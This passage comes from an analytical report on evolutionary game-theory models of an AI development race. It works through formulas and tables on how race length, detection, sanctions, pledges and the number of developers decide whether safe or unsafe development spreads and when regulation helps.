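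Whether the test holds also depends on how developers copy each other. Antal and colleagues prove that it holds for processes in which only the difference between payoffs matters, such as the Fermi rule. For the standard Moran process, where the ratio of fitnesses matters, they find that it holds only when selection is weak.

### Selection strength and background risk

The boundaries of the paper's three zones (compliance, dilemma and innovation) don't depend on the selection strength, β. This matters because nobody has measured β for AI developers. The boundaries come from the risk-dominance test and the collective threshold, and neither contains β. The collective threshold only compares what developers earn when all are safe with what they earn when all are unsafe. Selection strength can still change how completely the favoured strategy prevails.

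Han and his co-authors checked this numerically. For short races, they set β to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, first with all three strategies and then with only Always Safe and Always Unsafe. For calculations covering both short and long races, they used 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The same zones appeared each time. When selection is weak (low β), the transition between zones is gradual. In the two-strategy version of the worked race with β = 0.001, a population with a disaster risk of 0.6 would be unsafe about 87 per cent of the time, and one with a risk of 0.9 would be safe about 81 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, both figures are almost 100 per cent.

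Under strong selection, a population may take too long to reach these frequencies for them to be useful predictions. At a disaster risk of 0.8, just above the selection threshold, the stationary distribution for β = 0.1 is almost entirely safe. But if the population starts out unsafe, a safe newcomer takes over only about once in 13 trillion attempts. If one developer tried safe work every day, the change would take about 36 billion years on average. With β = 0.01, the chance is about one in 670, and the population could plausibly reach the predicted state. Antal and colleagues warn more generally that in coordination games with strong selection, a population can stay in one state for so long that the stationary distribution is a poor guide to what anyone will see.

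So the starting mix can still determine the outcome over any realistic period, even though random imitation was supposed to make it irrelevant. This weakens the prediction most when the disaster risk is moderately above the selection threshold and unsafe development is already common. The prediction is more reliable at low disaster risks, where there is no tipping point and unsafe development spreads from any starting mix.

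A background risk that strikes safe and unsafe developers alike has the same effect as weaker selection, meaning that payoffs have less influence on whom developers copy. If every developer loses everything with the same additional probability r, each payoff in the table is multiplied by 1 − r, and so is every difference between payoffs. Since the Fermi rule uses only β times a difference, this is equivalent to replacing β with β(1 − r). A background risk of 50 per cent, for example, reduces a selection strength of 0.1 to 0.05. Both sides of the risk-dominance test shrink in the same proportion, so the selection threshold doesn't move. The collective threshold doesn't move either.

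## Telling a short race from a long one

The length of the race moves both the collective and selection thresholds, while selection strength and background risk move neither. *To Regulate or Not* distinguishes two regimes by comparing the prize per round, B/W, with the market income per round, b. A race is short (the "early" regime) if B/W is far larger than b, and long (the "late" regime) if B/W is far smaller than b. In the worked example, the prize is worth 100 per round and market income is 4, so the race is short. If the same prize took a million rounds to win, it would be worth 0.01 per round, and the race would be long.

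### A ratio of incomes

Neither definition is given in years. Multiplying both sides of the comparison by W gives a comparison between the prize, B, and Wb, the total income the market offers in the time a safe developer needs to finish. In the worked race, B is 10,000 and Wb is 400. The advantage of this version is that it doesn't depend on the length of a round. Counting in quarters instead of months divides the number of rounds by three but triples the income in each, so Wb stays the same.

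A larger prize therefore makes a race shorter, even if the number of rounds stays the same. For example, two races might each last 10,000 rounds, with a market income of 4 per round. In the first, the prize is 10,000, or 1 per round, which is a quarter of the market income. In the second, the prize is a million, or 100 per round, which makes the race as short as the worked example of 100 rounds. A race can also become longer without adding rounds, if the developers' existing products start to earn much more.

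Whether a race is short or long in the model depends on the prize and the market income as well as on time, but the authors sometimes describe the regimes as if only time mattered. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, their article for general readers in The Conversation, defines length as the time a simulated race took to reach its objective, and recommends that regulators establish how long different races are likely to last. This definition is harmless in the simulations, where the prize and the market income stay fixed and only W varies, but it could mislead a regulator who sorted real races by their expected finishing dates. A ten-year race for an enormous prize may be short in the model's sense, while a one-year race for a small improvement to a very profitable product may be long.

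In their July 2019 preprint, Han and colleagues also argued that advertising artificial general intelligence (AI able to do a broad range of intellectual tasks) as imminent might accelerate the race and reduce safety precautions. In terms of the ratio, such talk lowers the number of rounds developers think they have left, and may also raise the prize they imagine. The argument is plausible, but the model doesn't test it. Developers in the model copy others based on what those others actually earn, and have no beliefs about the finish line that an announcement could change.

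### Thresholds for any race length

The supplement to the January 2020 version gives conditions that hold at any race length, before any simplification for short or long races. Developers earn more on average if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

B/(2W) + π_SS > (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + π_UU).

Solving for the disaster risk gives the collective threshold:

p_r > 1 − (B + 2Wπ_SS)/(sB + 2Wπ_UU).

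The selection thresholds come from the risk-dominance test. For Always Safe against Always Unsafe, the result is

p_r > 1 − [B + 2W(π_SS + π_SU)]/[3sB + 2W(π_US + π_UU)].

The 3s in the denominator comes from adding the whole prize an unsafe developer wins against a safe rival to the half it gets when it ties with an unsafe one.

For Conditionally Safe against Always Unsafe, the threshold is

p_r > 1 − [B + 2W(π_SS + π_UU) − 2s(π_UU − π_SU)]/[3sB + 4Wπ_UU + 2s(π_US − π_UU)].

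The terms that begin with 2s correct for the first round, when the Conditionally Safe developer still works safely. They change the threshold by at most about 0.0001 in the races below. Without them, all three thresholds depend on B and W only through the ratio B/W, which is why the regimes can be defined without reference to calendar time.

The paper plots some of these boundaries on charts. I calculated the values in the next table from the formulas, using the paper's usual values (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000) and a detection probability of 0.1. The round incomes are then π_SS = 1, π_SU = 0.84, π_US = 2.16 and π_UU = 1.98.

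| Rounds a safe developer needs (W) | Prize per round (B/W) | Collective threshold | Selection threshold, Conditionally Safe | Selection threshold, Always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Race length affects what developers do far more than what is best for them. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the selection threshold for Conditionally Safe falls by 0.52, while the collective threshold rises by 0.16.

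The collective threshold changes little with race length because it compares two situations in which the developers tie. Unsafe developers who tie for the prize get 1.5 times as much of it per round as safe ones who tie, because they finish sooner. In round income, two unsafe developers earn 1.98 each and two safe ones earn 1 each. In a longer race, the prize matters less and round income matters more, but both favour unsafe work by a broadly similar factor. With a detection probability of 0.5, as in the worked race, both factors are exactly 1.5, so the collective threshold is one third at every race length.

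Selection depends on what happens when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, and that depends heavily on the length of the race. In a short race of 67 rounds, the safe developer loses a prize of 10,000, which makes up nearly all of the possible earnings and far outweighs one bad round. In a long race of several hundred thousand rounds, the prize hardly counts, and the safe developer loses mainly some market share. A Conditionally Safe developer loses that share only in the opening round, so one bad round is all it loses by starting safely.

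An Always Safe developer loses market share throughout the race, and its selection threshold falls by only 0.22. Most of the effect of race length at this level of detection therefore comes from the developers who retaliate.

### Where the dilemma reverses

In the upper rows of the table, both selection thresholds lie above the collective one. A disaster risk between the collective threshold and the selection thresholds puts the race in the dilemma zone, where developers would earn more if all worked safely but imitation favours unsafe work. In a race of 100 rounds, this zone covers disaster risks from 0.34 to 0.77.

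For Conditionally Safe developers, the order of the thresholds changes at about 9,300 rounds, where the prize per round has fallen to roughly a quarter of the market income. Both thresholds are then 0.45, so there is no dilemma between Conditionally Safe and Always Unsafe at any disaster risk. In longer races the dilemma is reversed. At a million rounds, if the disaster risk is between 0.25 and 0.49, developers would earn more if all were unsafe, but imitation favours the Conditionally Safe strategy. The paper places the change at about the same point, and recommends promoting risk-taking beyond 10,000 development steps if the disaster risk is below the collective threshold.

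How far should anybody rely on this reversal? With detection at 0.1, it depends on the doubtful entry in the payoff table that spares a retaliating developer from disaster. Suppose that this developer faces the same risk as its unsafe rival. Its selection threshold then becomes approximately

1 − (B + 2Wπ_SS)/(3sB + 2Wπ_UU),

which differs from the collective threshold only in having 3sB where the other has sB. It is therefore always the higher of the two. It would be 0.65 at 10,000 rounds and 0.50 at a million, and the reversal would never come. The Always Safe threshold doesn't fall below the collective one at this level of detection either.

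The case for a reversed dilemma is stronger in an industry where unsafe work is often detected. At a detection probability of 0.5, the Always Safe threshold falls to the collective threshold of one third at exactly 10,000 rounds and keeps falling in longer races. The disputed entry does not affect this result, because Always Safe developers never retaliate.

### From unsafe to safe in the simulations

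Han and his co-authors calculated how often a population of 100 developers would follow each strategy at different race lengths, with a disaster risk of 0.6 and a selection strength of 0.1. Always Unsafe dominates in short races, and the two safe strategies do in long ones. When the disaster risk is well above 0.8, Always Unsafe disappears in both.

With detection at 0.1, the population in the published equations is in the Always Unsafe state practically all the time in a race of 1,000 rounds, about 5 per cent of the time at 10,000 rounds and about 2 per cent at a million. Most of the drop comes between 1,000 and 10,000 rounds because the Conditionally Safe threshold passes 0.6 at about 2,900 rounds. At that length, the prize is worth about 3.5 per round, slightly less than the market income of 4.

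The July 2019 preprint has an earlier version of the same calculation, with a disaster risk of 0.75 and a selection strength of 0.01. Always Unsafe again dominates the short races, but in the long ones all three strategies persist and the safe ones are only slightly more common. The weaker selection explains much of this difference, because payoff gaps in a long race are so small. Han and colleagues also observed that changing the disaster risk alters behaviour much more sharply in short races than in long ones.

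### Between the regimes

"Far larger" and "far smaller" leave a wide range of races that are neither short nor long. With the usual numbers, B/W equals b at 2,500 rounds, but nothing special happens at that length. The thresholds there are 0.40 for the collective comparison, 0.62 for Conditionally Safe and 0.71 for Always Safe.

The two safe strategies can also fare differently in this band. At a disaster risk of 0.6, Conditionally Safe has the advantage over Always Unsafe from about 2,900 rounds, but Always Safe has it only from about 21,700. Between those lengths, unsafe developers tend to replace Always Safe ones, and Conditionally Safe developers tend to replace unsafe ones. Always Safe can then spread again by chance. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, though the population is safe most of the time. At 10,000 rounds, it is Conditionally Safe about two thirds of the time. If developers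 could choose only between Always Safe and Always Unsafe, the population would be unsafe about three quarters of the time.

At a lower disaster risk, the recommended policy changes twice as races get longer. With a risk of 0.4, races of up to about 2,700 rounds are in the original dilemma zone, where enforcing safety would raise developer welfare. Between about 2,700 and 14,100 rounds, unsafe work is best for developers and evolution selects it, so no intervention is needed. Longer races are in the reversed dilemma zone, where evolution selects safe work even though unsafe work would be better for developers, so the recommended policy is to encourage risk.

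Simplified formulas for very short or very long races are inaccurate in the middle of this range. At 10,000 rounds and a disaster risk of 0.4, the short-race formulas give a collective threshold of 0.33 and a selection threshold of 0.78, so a regulator using them would enforce safety. The long-race formulas give 0.49 and, for Conditionally Safe, 0.25, so a regulator using them would promote risk. The general formulas give 0.45 and 0.44. A risk of 0.4 is below both, so a regulator should do neither.

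*To Regulate or Not* concludes that a regulator needs to know only whether a win will come early or late, not exactly when. This holds for very short and very long races. Between 100,000 rounds and a million, for example, the collective threshold and the Conditionally Safe threshold each change by 0.03 or less. But between about 2,000 and 20,000 rounds, misestimating the prize or the race length by a factor of five can reverse the recommendation.

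Later work has mostly studied very short and very long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues analysed races of 100 and a million rounds, but none in between. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the prize was about 2.8 times the market income of the whole race. That is close to the ratio of 2.5 for the 1,000-round race in the table, so the race in the experiment was only moderately short.

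## Short races: when to enforce safety

In a short race, the prize far outweighs everything a developer earns along the way, so the thresholds depend only on the speed of unsafe work, s, and the disaster risk, p_r. *To Regulate or Not* concludes from these that a safety rule raises developer welfare only when the disaster risk is intermediate.

### The two thresholds

Without round income, which is negligible here, the condition for the collective threshold becomes

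B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)sB/(2W).

Dividing both sides by B/(2W) gives 1 > (1 − p_r)s, and therefore

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the risk outweighs the speed advantage once p_r exceeds one third.

For the selection threshold, the risk-dominance test without round income becomes

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/(2W)) = (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W),

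which simplifies to 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 is the number of half-prizes an unsafe developer wins: two against a safe rival and one in a tie with an unsafe rival. A safe developer never wins more than one. For s = 1.5, the selection threshold is 0.78.

| Speed of unsafe work (s) | Collective threshold | Selection threshold | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
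| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The gap, 2/(3s), is widest when cutting corners saves hardly any time, because in this model any lead wins the whole prize. With a speed advantage of 10 per cent, an unsafe industry reaches the prize only slightly sooner than a safe one, yet each developer still has to cut corners to avoid losing. The model therefore gives a regulator no reason to think the problem minor because skipping the tests saves only a few weeks.

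### The three zones

The 2020 paper's model has no regulator, so a safety mandate in the table below means that all developers work safely, with no enforcement cost. The payoffs are this report's own calculations from the published formulas, using the worked race.

| Disaster risk | Zone | What spreads | Average payoff | Payoff if all did the opposite | Effect of a safety mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
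| 0.1 | Innovation | Unsafe work | 68.9 | 51 | −17.9 |
| 0.4 | Dilemma | Unsafe work | 45.9 | 51 | +5.1 |
| 0.6 | Dilemma | Unsafe work | 30.6 | 51 | +20.4 |
| 0.75 | Dilemma | Unsafe work | 19.1 | 51 | +31.9 |
| 0.9 | Compliance | Safe work | 51 | 7.7 | 0 |

When the risk is below 0.33, the race is in the innovation zone, where developers work unsafely and would earn less if they all worked safely. At a risk of 0.1, a safety mandate would reduce their average payoff by about a quarter. Han and his co-authors find that developer welfare in short races is highest in this zone, where risk is low and unsafe work is very fast, so a misplaced mandate also does the most damage there. This conclusion leaves out harm to outsiders and depends on measuring earnings per round.

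In the dilemma zone, where the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers still work unsafely, although they would all earn more if they all worked safely. This is the only zone where the paper recommends enforcing safety in a short race. The benefit of enforcement is small near the lower boundary and grows steadily with the risk.

When the risk is above 0.78, in the compliance zone, imitation favours safe work without any rule. The paper concludes that regulation would have no effect there, though encouragement might help while developers are still experimenting and not yet copying the most successful behaviour.

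The long-run frequencies for 100 developers fit these zones. Almost all work is unsafe at a disaster risk of 0.6 and safe at 0.9. A later model gives much the same pattern, although its race is only moderately short and it includes a fourth strategy, which starts with unsafe work and then copies the rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* lists that model's predictions as 99 per cent unsafe play at a risk of 0.1, 98 per cent at 0.6 and 2 per cent at 0.9.

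In the model, developers are worst off when the technology's risk is slightly too low to deter them. Their average payoff falls from 76.5 at zero risk to about 18 just below the selection threshold, then jumps to 51 once the risk is high enough to deter everyone.

In the compliance zone, a mandate can still make a difference if the industry already works unsafely. At a risk of 0.9 and a selection strength of 0.1, a lone safe developer among 99 unsafe ones has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being copied by all the others, so the industry could switch within a few years if somebody tried safe work every day. At a risk of 0.8, imitation still favours the switch in theory, but it would practically never happen without a mandate.

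Whether the rule has to be permanent depends on the disaster risk. Below a risk of about 0.67 there is no tipping point, so in that part of the dilemma zone corner-cutting would soon spread again if the rule ended. Between 0.67 and 0.78, an industry that had become safe would usually stay safe, so a temporary rule might be enough.

A regulator who can't tell which zone a race is in may still be able to use a rough estimate of the risk. In the worked race, if developers would otherwise work unsafely, a mandate changes their average payoff per round by 76.5p_r − 25.5. This is linear in the risk p_r, so the expected change depends only on the average of the plausible risks. If 0.1 and 0.6 seem equally likely, the average is 0.35, and a mandate would be expected to raise the average payoff by about 1.3 per round. At risks above 0.78, a mandate brings no gain or loss if the developers would be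 safe anyway.

### Why copying an unsafe rival comes too late

Conditionally Safe developers do no more to protect safety than Always Safe ones, because an unsafe rival gains its half-step lead in the first round, before they have a move to copy. In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues likewise found that adding the conditional strategy neither changes the dynamics nor makes safe outcomes more common. They contrast this with the usual models of reciprocity, in which copying sustains cooperation.

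A small change to the payoffs shows how much depends on that half step. Suppose that the developer who retaliates could catch up and tie, and that it then faced the same disaster risk as its rival. Each would get (1 − p_r)sB/(2W). The risk-dominance test would become

B/(2W) + (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) > 2(1 − p_r)sB/(2W),

which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s. This is the collective threshold, so the dilemma between Conditionally Safe and Always Unsafe would disappear at every level of risk. In a real industry, much would turn on whether a careful company that notices a rival's shortcuts can still catch up, or at least keep a fair share of the market after coming second.

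### Detection and the loss of the prize

Detection fails for a similar reason. A developer caught working unsafely loses that round's income but keeps its lead. In the worked race, the selection threshold is 0.775 with no monitoring and 0.76 if monitoring catches unsafe work in every round. Perfect monitoring would therefore leave nearly all of the dilemma zone in place.

Han and his co-authors also tried a longer penalty, in which customers avoid a developer for many rounds after its unsafe behavior is discovered. The results for short races stayed the same because the penalty still didn't affect the prize.

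A penalty that took away the prize would work very differently. Let d be the probability, over the whole race, that a regulator catches an unsafe winner and makes it forfeit the prize. The developer then keeps the prize only if it escapes both the disaster and the regulator, which has probability (1 − p_r)(1 − d). For an unsafe developer this is the same as facing a disaster risk of

p_r + d − p_r·d.

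At a disaster risk of 0.6, a forfeiture probability of about 0.44 raises the combined risk to the selection threshold of 0.78. A detection chance of only 0.9 per cent per round would produce that forfeiture probability over the 67 rounds an unsafe developer needs. Rare checks that can disqualify the winner are therefore more effective than constant checks that can only take away a round's sales.

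A weak version of this penalty could be worse for developers than none. If d were 0.2 in the same race, the combined risk would be 0.68. Unsafe work would still spread, but developers' average income from the prize would fall from 30 to 24 per round. The loss could be larger in the innovation zone. At a disaster risk of 0.1, a forfeiture probability of 0.5 would halve that income from 67.5 to about 34 without changing anybody's behaviour, whereas a mandate would reduce it only to 50. These figures assume that the forfeited money is lost to all developers.

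### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues studied sanctions that slow a developer down. They added a strategy in which a developer always works safely and punishes a rival's unsafe move by slowing the rival, which also slows the punisher somewhat. Reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share research might slow a rival in this way.

If the punishment is strong enough to stop both developers completely, the unsafe one wins nothing against a punisher. That removes two of its three half-prizes and lowers the punishing strategy's selection threshold to 1 − 1/s, so selection favors punishers throughout the dilemma zone. Safety still isn't permanent, because safe developers who never punish do just as well as punishers while everyone is safe. Once these non-punishers are common, unsafe developers can spread again until punishers return,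 so the population cycles.

Sanctions leave the compliance zone unchanged, but they can do harm in the innovation zone. If punishing slows the punisher only a little and the rival a great deal, the punisher overtakes the rival and wins. Safe work then spreads even where developers would earn more from unsafe work.

The same paper tested rewards, using a strategy in which a developer gives up some of its own speed to speed up safe rivals. Rewards usually reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone less than sanctions did, but they did no harm in the innovation zone. The paper therefore favors rewards when nobody knows the risk, and sanctions for technologies that are clearly dangerous, such as new aircraft or medical products.

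To sanction only the dilemma zone, a regulator would have to know the disaster risk and how much speed unsafe work gains. Han, Santos and colleagues (2021) concede in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that such data usually don't exist early in a technology's life, even if the regulator can judge how long the race will last. They consider incentives much harder to get right here than in a standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

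Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose voluntary pledges as a way to avoid over-regulation in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, two developers can agree before a race to work safely. The agreement holds only if both accept it, and only a developer who breaks it is sanctioned, either by the other developer or by an outside institution. A developer who refuses the agreement can work unsafely without punishment.

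In the innovation zone, developers can refuse the pledge and keep the benefits of speed. In the dilemma zone, the pledge prevents the lost half step, because a developer who is willing to pledge learns before the first round whether its rival will join. If the rival refuses, both work unsafely from the start and tie. Apart from the cost of making the pledge, the payoffs match those of the modified race above, so the selection threshold against developers who openly refuse is again 1 − 1/s. The sanction is needed only for those who pledge and then cheat. The paper reports less unsafe work in the dilemma zone than with punishment alone, and good outcomes for developers in all three zones.

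This depends on catching cheats and slowing them down. If nobody could verify a pledge, whoever was willing to lie would regain the half-step lead.

### More than two developers

The collective threshold stays the same with N developers in the race. If all N are safe and tie, each gets B/(NW) per round. If all N are unsafe, each gets (1 − p_r)sB/(NW). N cancels when these payoffs are compared, which leaves p_r > 1 − 1/s.

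The selection threshold rises, however. The risk-dominance test for larger groups adds up a strategy's payoffs over every possible mix of safe and unsafe developers in the race. Without round income, a safe developer earns something only when all N are safe, so its total is B/(NW). An unsafe developer always earns something. It takes the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on. Its total is (1 − p_r)(sB/W)H_N, where

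H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

Safety has the larger total when 1/N > (1 − p_r)sH_N, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

For two developers H_N is 1.5, so N·H_N is 3, as before.

| Developers in the race (s = 1.5) | N·H_N | Collective threshold | Selection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The innovation zone stays the same size, while the dilemma zone expands to cover most of the compliance zone. As the group grows without limit, the selection threshold approaches 1, and in the limit safety does not spread at any disaster risk below 1.

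One developer that cuts corners is enough to take the prize from every safe developer, and the chance of facing at least one grows quickly with the number of rivals. If half of an industry works safely, the chance that a safe developer has no unsafe rivals is 50 per cent with one rival, about 6 per cent with four, and 0.2 per cent with nine.

The temptation to cut corners also grows with the number of developers. In a group of ten, a developer can expect only a tenth of the prize if everyone is safe, but could win all of it by being the only one to cut corners. At a disaster risk of 0.6, switching to unsafe work in an otherwise safe group multiplies a developer's expected prize by 1.2 with two developers, by 3 with five and by 6 with ten.

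Whether a safety mandate helps can depend on the number of developers. At a disaster risk of 0.9, two developers would work safely without a mandate, but five would work unsafely and earn about 3 each per round. A mandate would raise this to about 20. If the rest of the model holds, the two-developer thresholds probably understate how often a short race needs a mandate, because most real races have more than two developers.

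*Humans Are More Diverse* reports that when language models played the game in groups of three to five, unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. This is weak evidence against the formula, because the formula describes a population that copies its most successful members, and the language models were answering prompts.

A developer can also have many rivals by competing in several separate two-developer races. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated industries made up of such races. The dilemma zone hardly changed when developers were arranged in a grid with four or eight rivals each, but unsafe work became much less common when a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator in the second kind of industry could concentrate on a few developers and influence the rest through them.

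## Long races: when the model favours risk-taking

In a long race, a developer earns almost all of its income from ordinary sales, because the prize is worth very little when spread over so many rounds. *To Regulate or Not* finds that safe strategies then prevail over a wide range of disaster risks. Some of these risks are so low that developers would earn more if they all cut corners, and in those cases the paper recommends that regulators promote risk-taking. How sound this advice is depends mainly on how often unsafe work is discovered.

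### The thresholds without the prize

With the prize left out, developers earn more on average if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

π_SS > (1 − p_r)π_UU.

Two safe developers earn b/2 − c each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_fo²)b/2 before any disaster. The collective threshold is therefore

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)).

In a long race, the speed of unsafe work, s, no longer affects whether an unsafe industry earns more than a safe one. Speed helps an unsafe industry in a short race because it reaches the prize sooner, but in a long race the prize adds too little to matter. Two unsafe developers are also equally fast, so they split the market in half just as two safe ones do. They gain only by avoiding the cost of safe work. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, safe work costs each developer half of its income of 2, so a developer would accept a disaster risk of up to one half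 to avoid that cost. If b is less than 2c, two safe developers run at a loss, and no disaster risk is high enough to make safe work pay better.

In long races, the threshold depends on the square of the detection probability rather than on speed. If one of two unsafe developers is caught, the customers go to the other, so the pair together loses nothing. They lose income only when both are caught in the same round. A detection probability of 0.1 therefore reduces their combined sales by 1 per cent.

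A Conditionally Safe developer with an Always Unsafe rival works unsafely in every round except the first, so it earns π_UU. The payoff table applies no disaster risk to this income. The unsafe rival earns (1 − p_r)π_UU, the same as it would against another unsafe developer. The risk-dominance test becomes π_SS + π_UU > 2(1 − p_r)π_UU, which gives

p_r > ½[1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²))].

This is exactly half of the collective threshold. For Always Safe, the test is π_SS + π_SU > (1 − p_r)(π_US + π_UU), and the threshold is

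p_r > 1 − (π_SS + π_SU)/(π_US + π_UU).

The table gives the three thresholds for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, calculated from these formulas.

| Detection probability | Collective threshold | Selection threshold, Conditionally Safe | Selection threshold, Always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
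| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | favoured at any risk |

The paper's supplement proves that all three thresholds fall as detection rises, provided b is at least 2c. The highest value in the table is 0.64, so any long race between two such developers is in the compliance zone if the disaster risk is above 0.64, with or without monitoring.

In a long race, speed does not affect the first two thresholds, but it does affect the third, the Always Safe threshold, because a faster unsafe developer takes more of the market from a safe rival. Without detection, this threshold is 0.53 if unsafe work is 1.1 times as fast as safe work and 0.80 if it is three times as fast. The main text of the paper is therefore wrong to say that speed does not affect the zones in a long race. Cimpeanu and colleagues reprint the collective and Always Safe thresholds with the inequality signs reversed, and give the Always Safe threshold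 only for the case without detection, so the original paper is the better source for both.

### The reversed dilemma

In a race of a million rounds with a detection probability of 0.1 and a disaster risk of 0.4, two unsafe developers each expect 0.6 × 1.98, or 1.19, per round, while two safe ones each earn 1. Developers would do better if they all cut corners, but imitation doesn't usually lead to that outcome. With 100 developers and a selection strength of 0.1, the published equations imply that the population is Always Unsafe 13 per cent of the time, Always Safe 17 per cent and Conditionally Safe 70 per cent. The long-run average payoff is about 1.03.

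The population moves through the same cycle as in some races of intermediate length, from Always Safe to Always Unsafe to Conditionally Safe and back to Always Safe. The return to Always Safe depends on chance and is slow, so the population spends most of its time in Conditionally Safe.

Han and his co-authors find this reversed dilemma in two kinds of race. The first has an intermediate disaster risk and little detection, like the race above. The second has a low disaster risk and an intermediate level of detection. They recommend the same policy for both, but safe work spreads for a different reason in each, and the case for promoting risk is much weaker in the first.

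### Retaliators who escape the disaster

In the example, the contest between Conditionally Safe and Always Unsafe looks like this:

| | Rival is Conditionally Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally Safe | 1 | 1.98 |
| Always Unsafe | 1.19 | 1.19 |

When the two strategies meet, both developers work unsafely in all but the first of about 667,000 rounds. Yet the Conditionally Safe developer has an expected payoff of 1.98 per round, and the other developer has 1.19. The whole difference arises because the Conditionally Safe row of the payoff matrix leaves out the disaster factor.

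If only winners face the disaster, as in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a developer in a short race can escape it only by losing a valuable prize. In a long race the prize is worth almost nothing, so a developer who finishes half a step behind after hundreds of thousands of unsafe rounds gives up very little and avoids a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. It is hard to think of an industry that works like this, because if years of careless work can ruin the company that finishes first, they can presumably also ruin one that finishes a moment later.

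If the retaliating developer bears the same risk as its rival, the risk-dominance test simplifies to π_SS > (1 − p_r)π_UU, which is the condition for the collective threshold. The Conditionally Safe threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.49, and the reversed dilemma disappears. The equations then predict that the population is Always Unsafe 73 per cent of the time, Always Safe 7 per cent and Conditionally Safe 20 per cent. The paper doesn't report this calculation, but it finds the same threshold when a disaster can hit both competitors.

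A retaliator might bear only part of the risk, for example because the first company to finish is the first to have its product tested by the whole market. If the retaliator bears a fraction f of its rival's risk, its selection threshold is the collective threshold divided by 2 − f. At a disaster risk of 0.4, the reversed dilemma persists until f reaches about three quarters. The paper's conclusion therefore requires a substantial exemption from the risk, though not a complete one.

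Without any Conditionally Safe developers, the population in the example would be unsafe about 96 per cent of the time.

Even if the exemption is real, a regulator who promoted risk-taking would gain developers nothing. Each strategy in the table above earns more against the other than the other earns against itself, so each can spread while it is rare. The replicator equation leads to a stable mixture of about 81 per cent Conditionally Safe and 19 per cent Always Unsafe developers, in which everyone earns the same. Since an Always Unsafe developer earns 1.19 against either kind of rival, everyone in the mixture earns 1.19, which is also what they would earn if all of them were unsafe.

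The figures of 13, 17 and 70 per cent add up to 100, so they exclude such a mixture. This omission has little effect on the paper's own numbers, because with 100 developers and a selection strength of 0.1, chance would soon end the mixture. In a much larger industry, though, it could last.

### When detection rewards the safe developer

As detection becomes more likely, the Always Safe threshold falls much faster than the other two. It drops below the collective threshold at a detection probability of about 0.175 and below the Conditionally Safe threshold at about 0.385. Once the probability passes about 0.175, safe work can spread against the developers' common interest without retaliation.

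The cause is the extra sales that a safe developer makes when somebody discovers its rival's unsafe work. With a detection probability of 0.5 and a disaster risk of 0.2, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1 | 1.8 |
| Always Unsafe | 0.96 | 1.2 |

A developer earns more by working safely, whatever its rival does, but two safe developers earn 1 each, while two unsafe ones would earn 1.2 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which safe work takes the place of defection. The first developer to work safely profits from its rival's exposure, but loses that profit once the rival becomes safe too. Both then pay for safety without having gained any customers from it.

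In this race, the published equations give a population that is Always Unsafe only about 8 per cent of the time. No mixture of Always Safe and Always Unsafe improves developer welfare, because unsafe work never earns more. If a long race exists in which a regulator should encourage risk for the developers' sake, it is probably of this kind, where disasters are fairly unlikely and unsafe work is often discovered but quickly forgiven.

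Developer welfare excludes customers and bystanders. Harm to them of more than 0.2 per developer per round would outweigh the advantage of unsafe work here.

### Less monitoring or more

A regulator could encourage risk-taking by monitoring developers less. *To Regulate or Not* finds that less monitoring raises developer welfare throughout the reversed dilemma zone. When the disaster risk is low, less monitoring can remove the dilemma by moving the race into the innovation zone. When the risk is intermediate and detection is already low, the dilemma remains, but less monitoring makes unsafe work more common.

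Removing monitoring raises the average payoff much more in one of these two cases than in the other. In the race with a disaster risk of 0.2 and a detection probability of 0.5, the long-run average payoff is about 1.02. Without monitoring, the equations give an average payoff of about 1.46, with the population unsafe about three quarters of the time. In the race with a risk of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.1, retaliation rather than monitoring keeps the population safe, so removing monitoring raises the share of time in the unsafe state only from 13 to 14 per cent and the average payoff by less than half a per cent.

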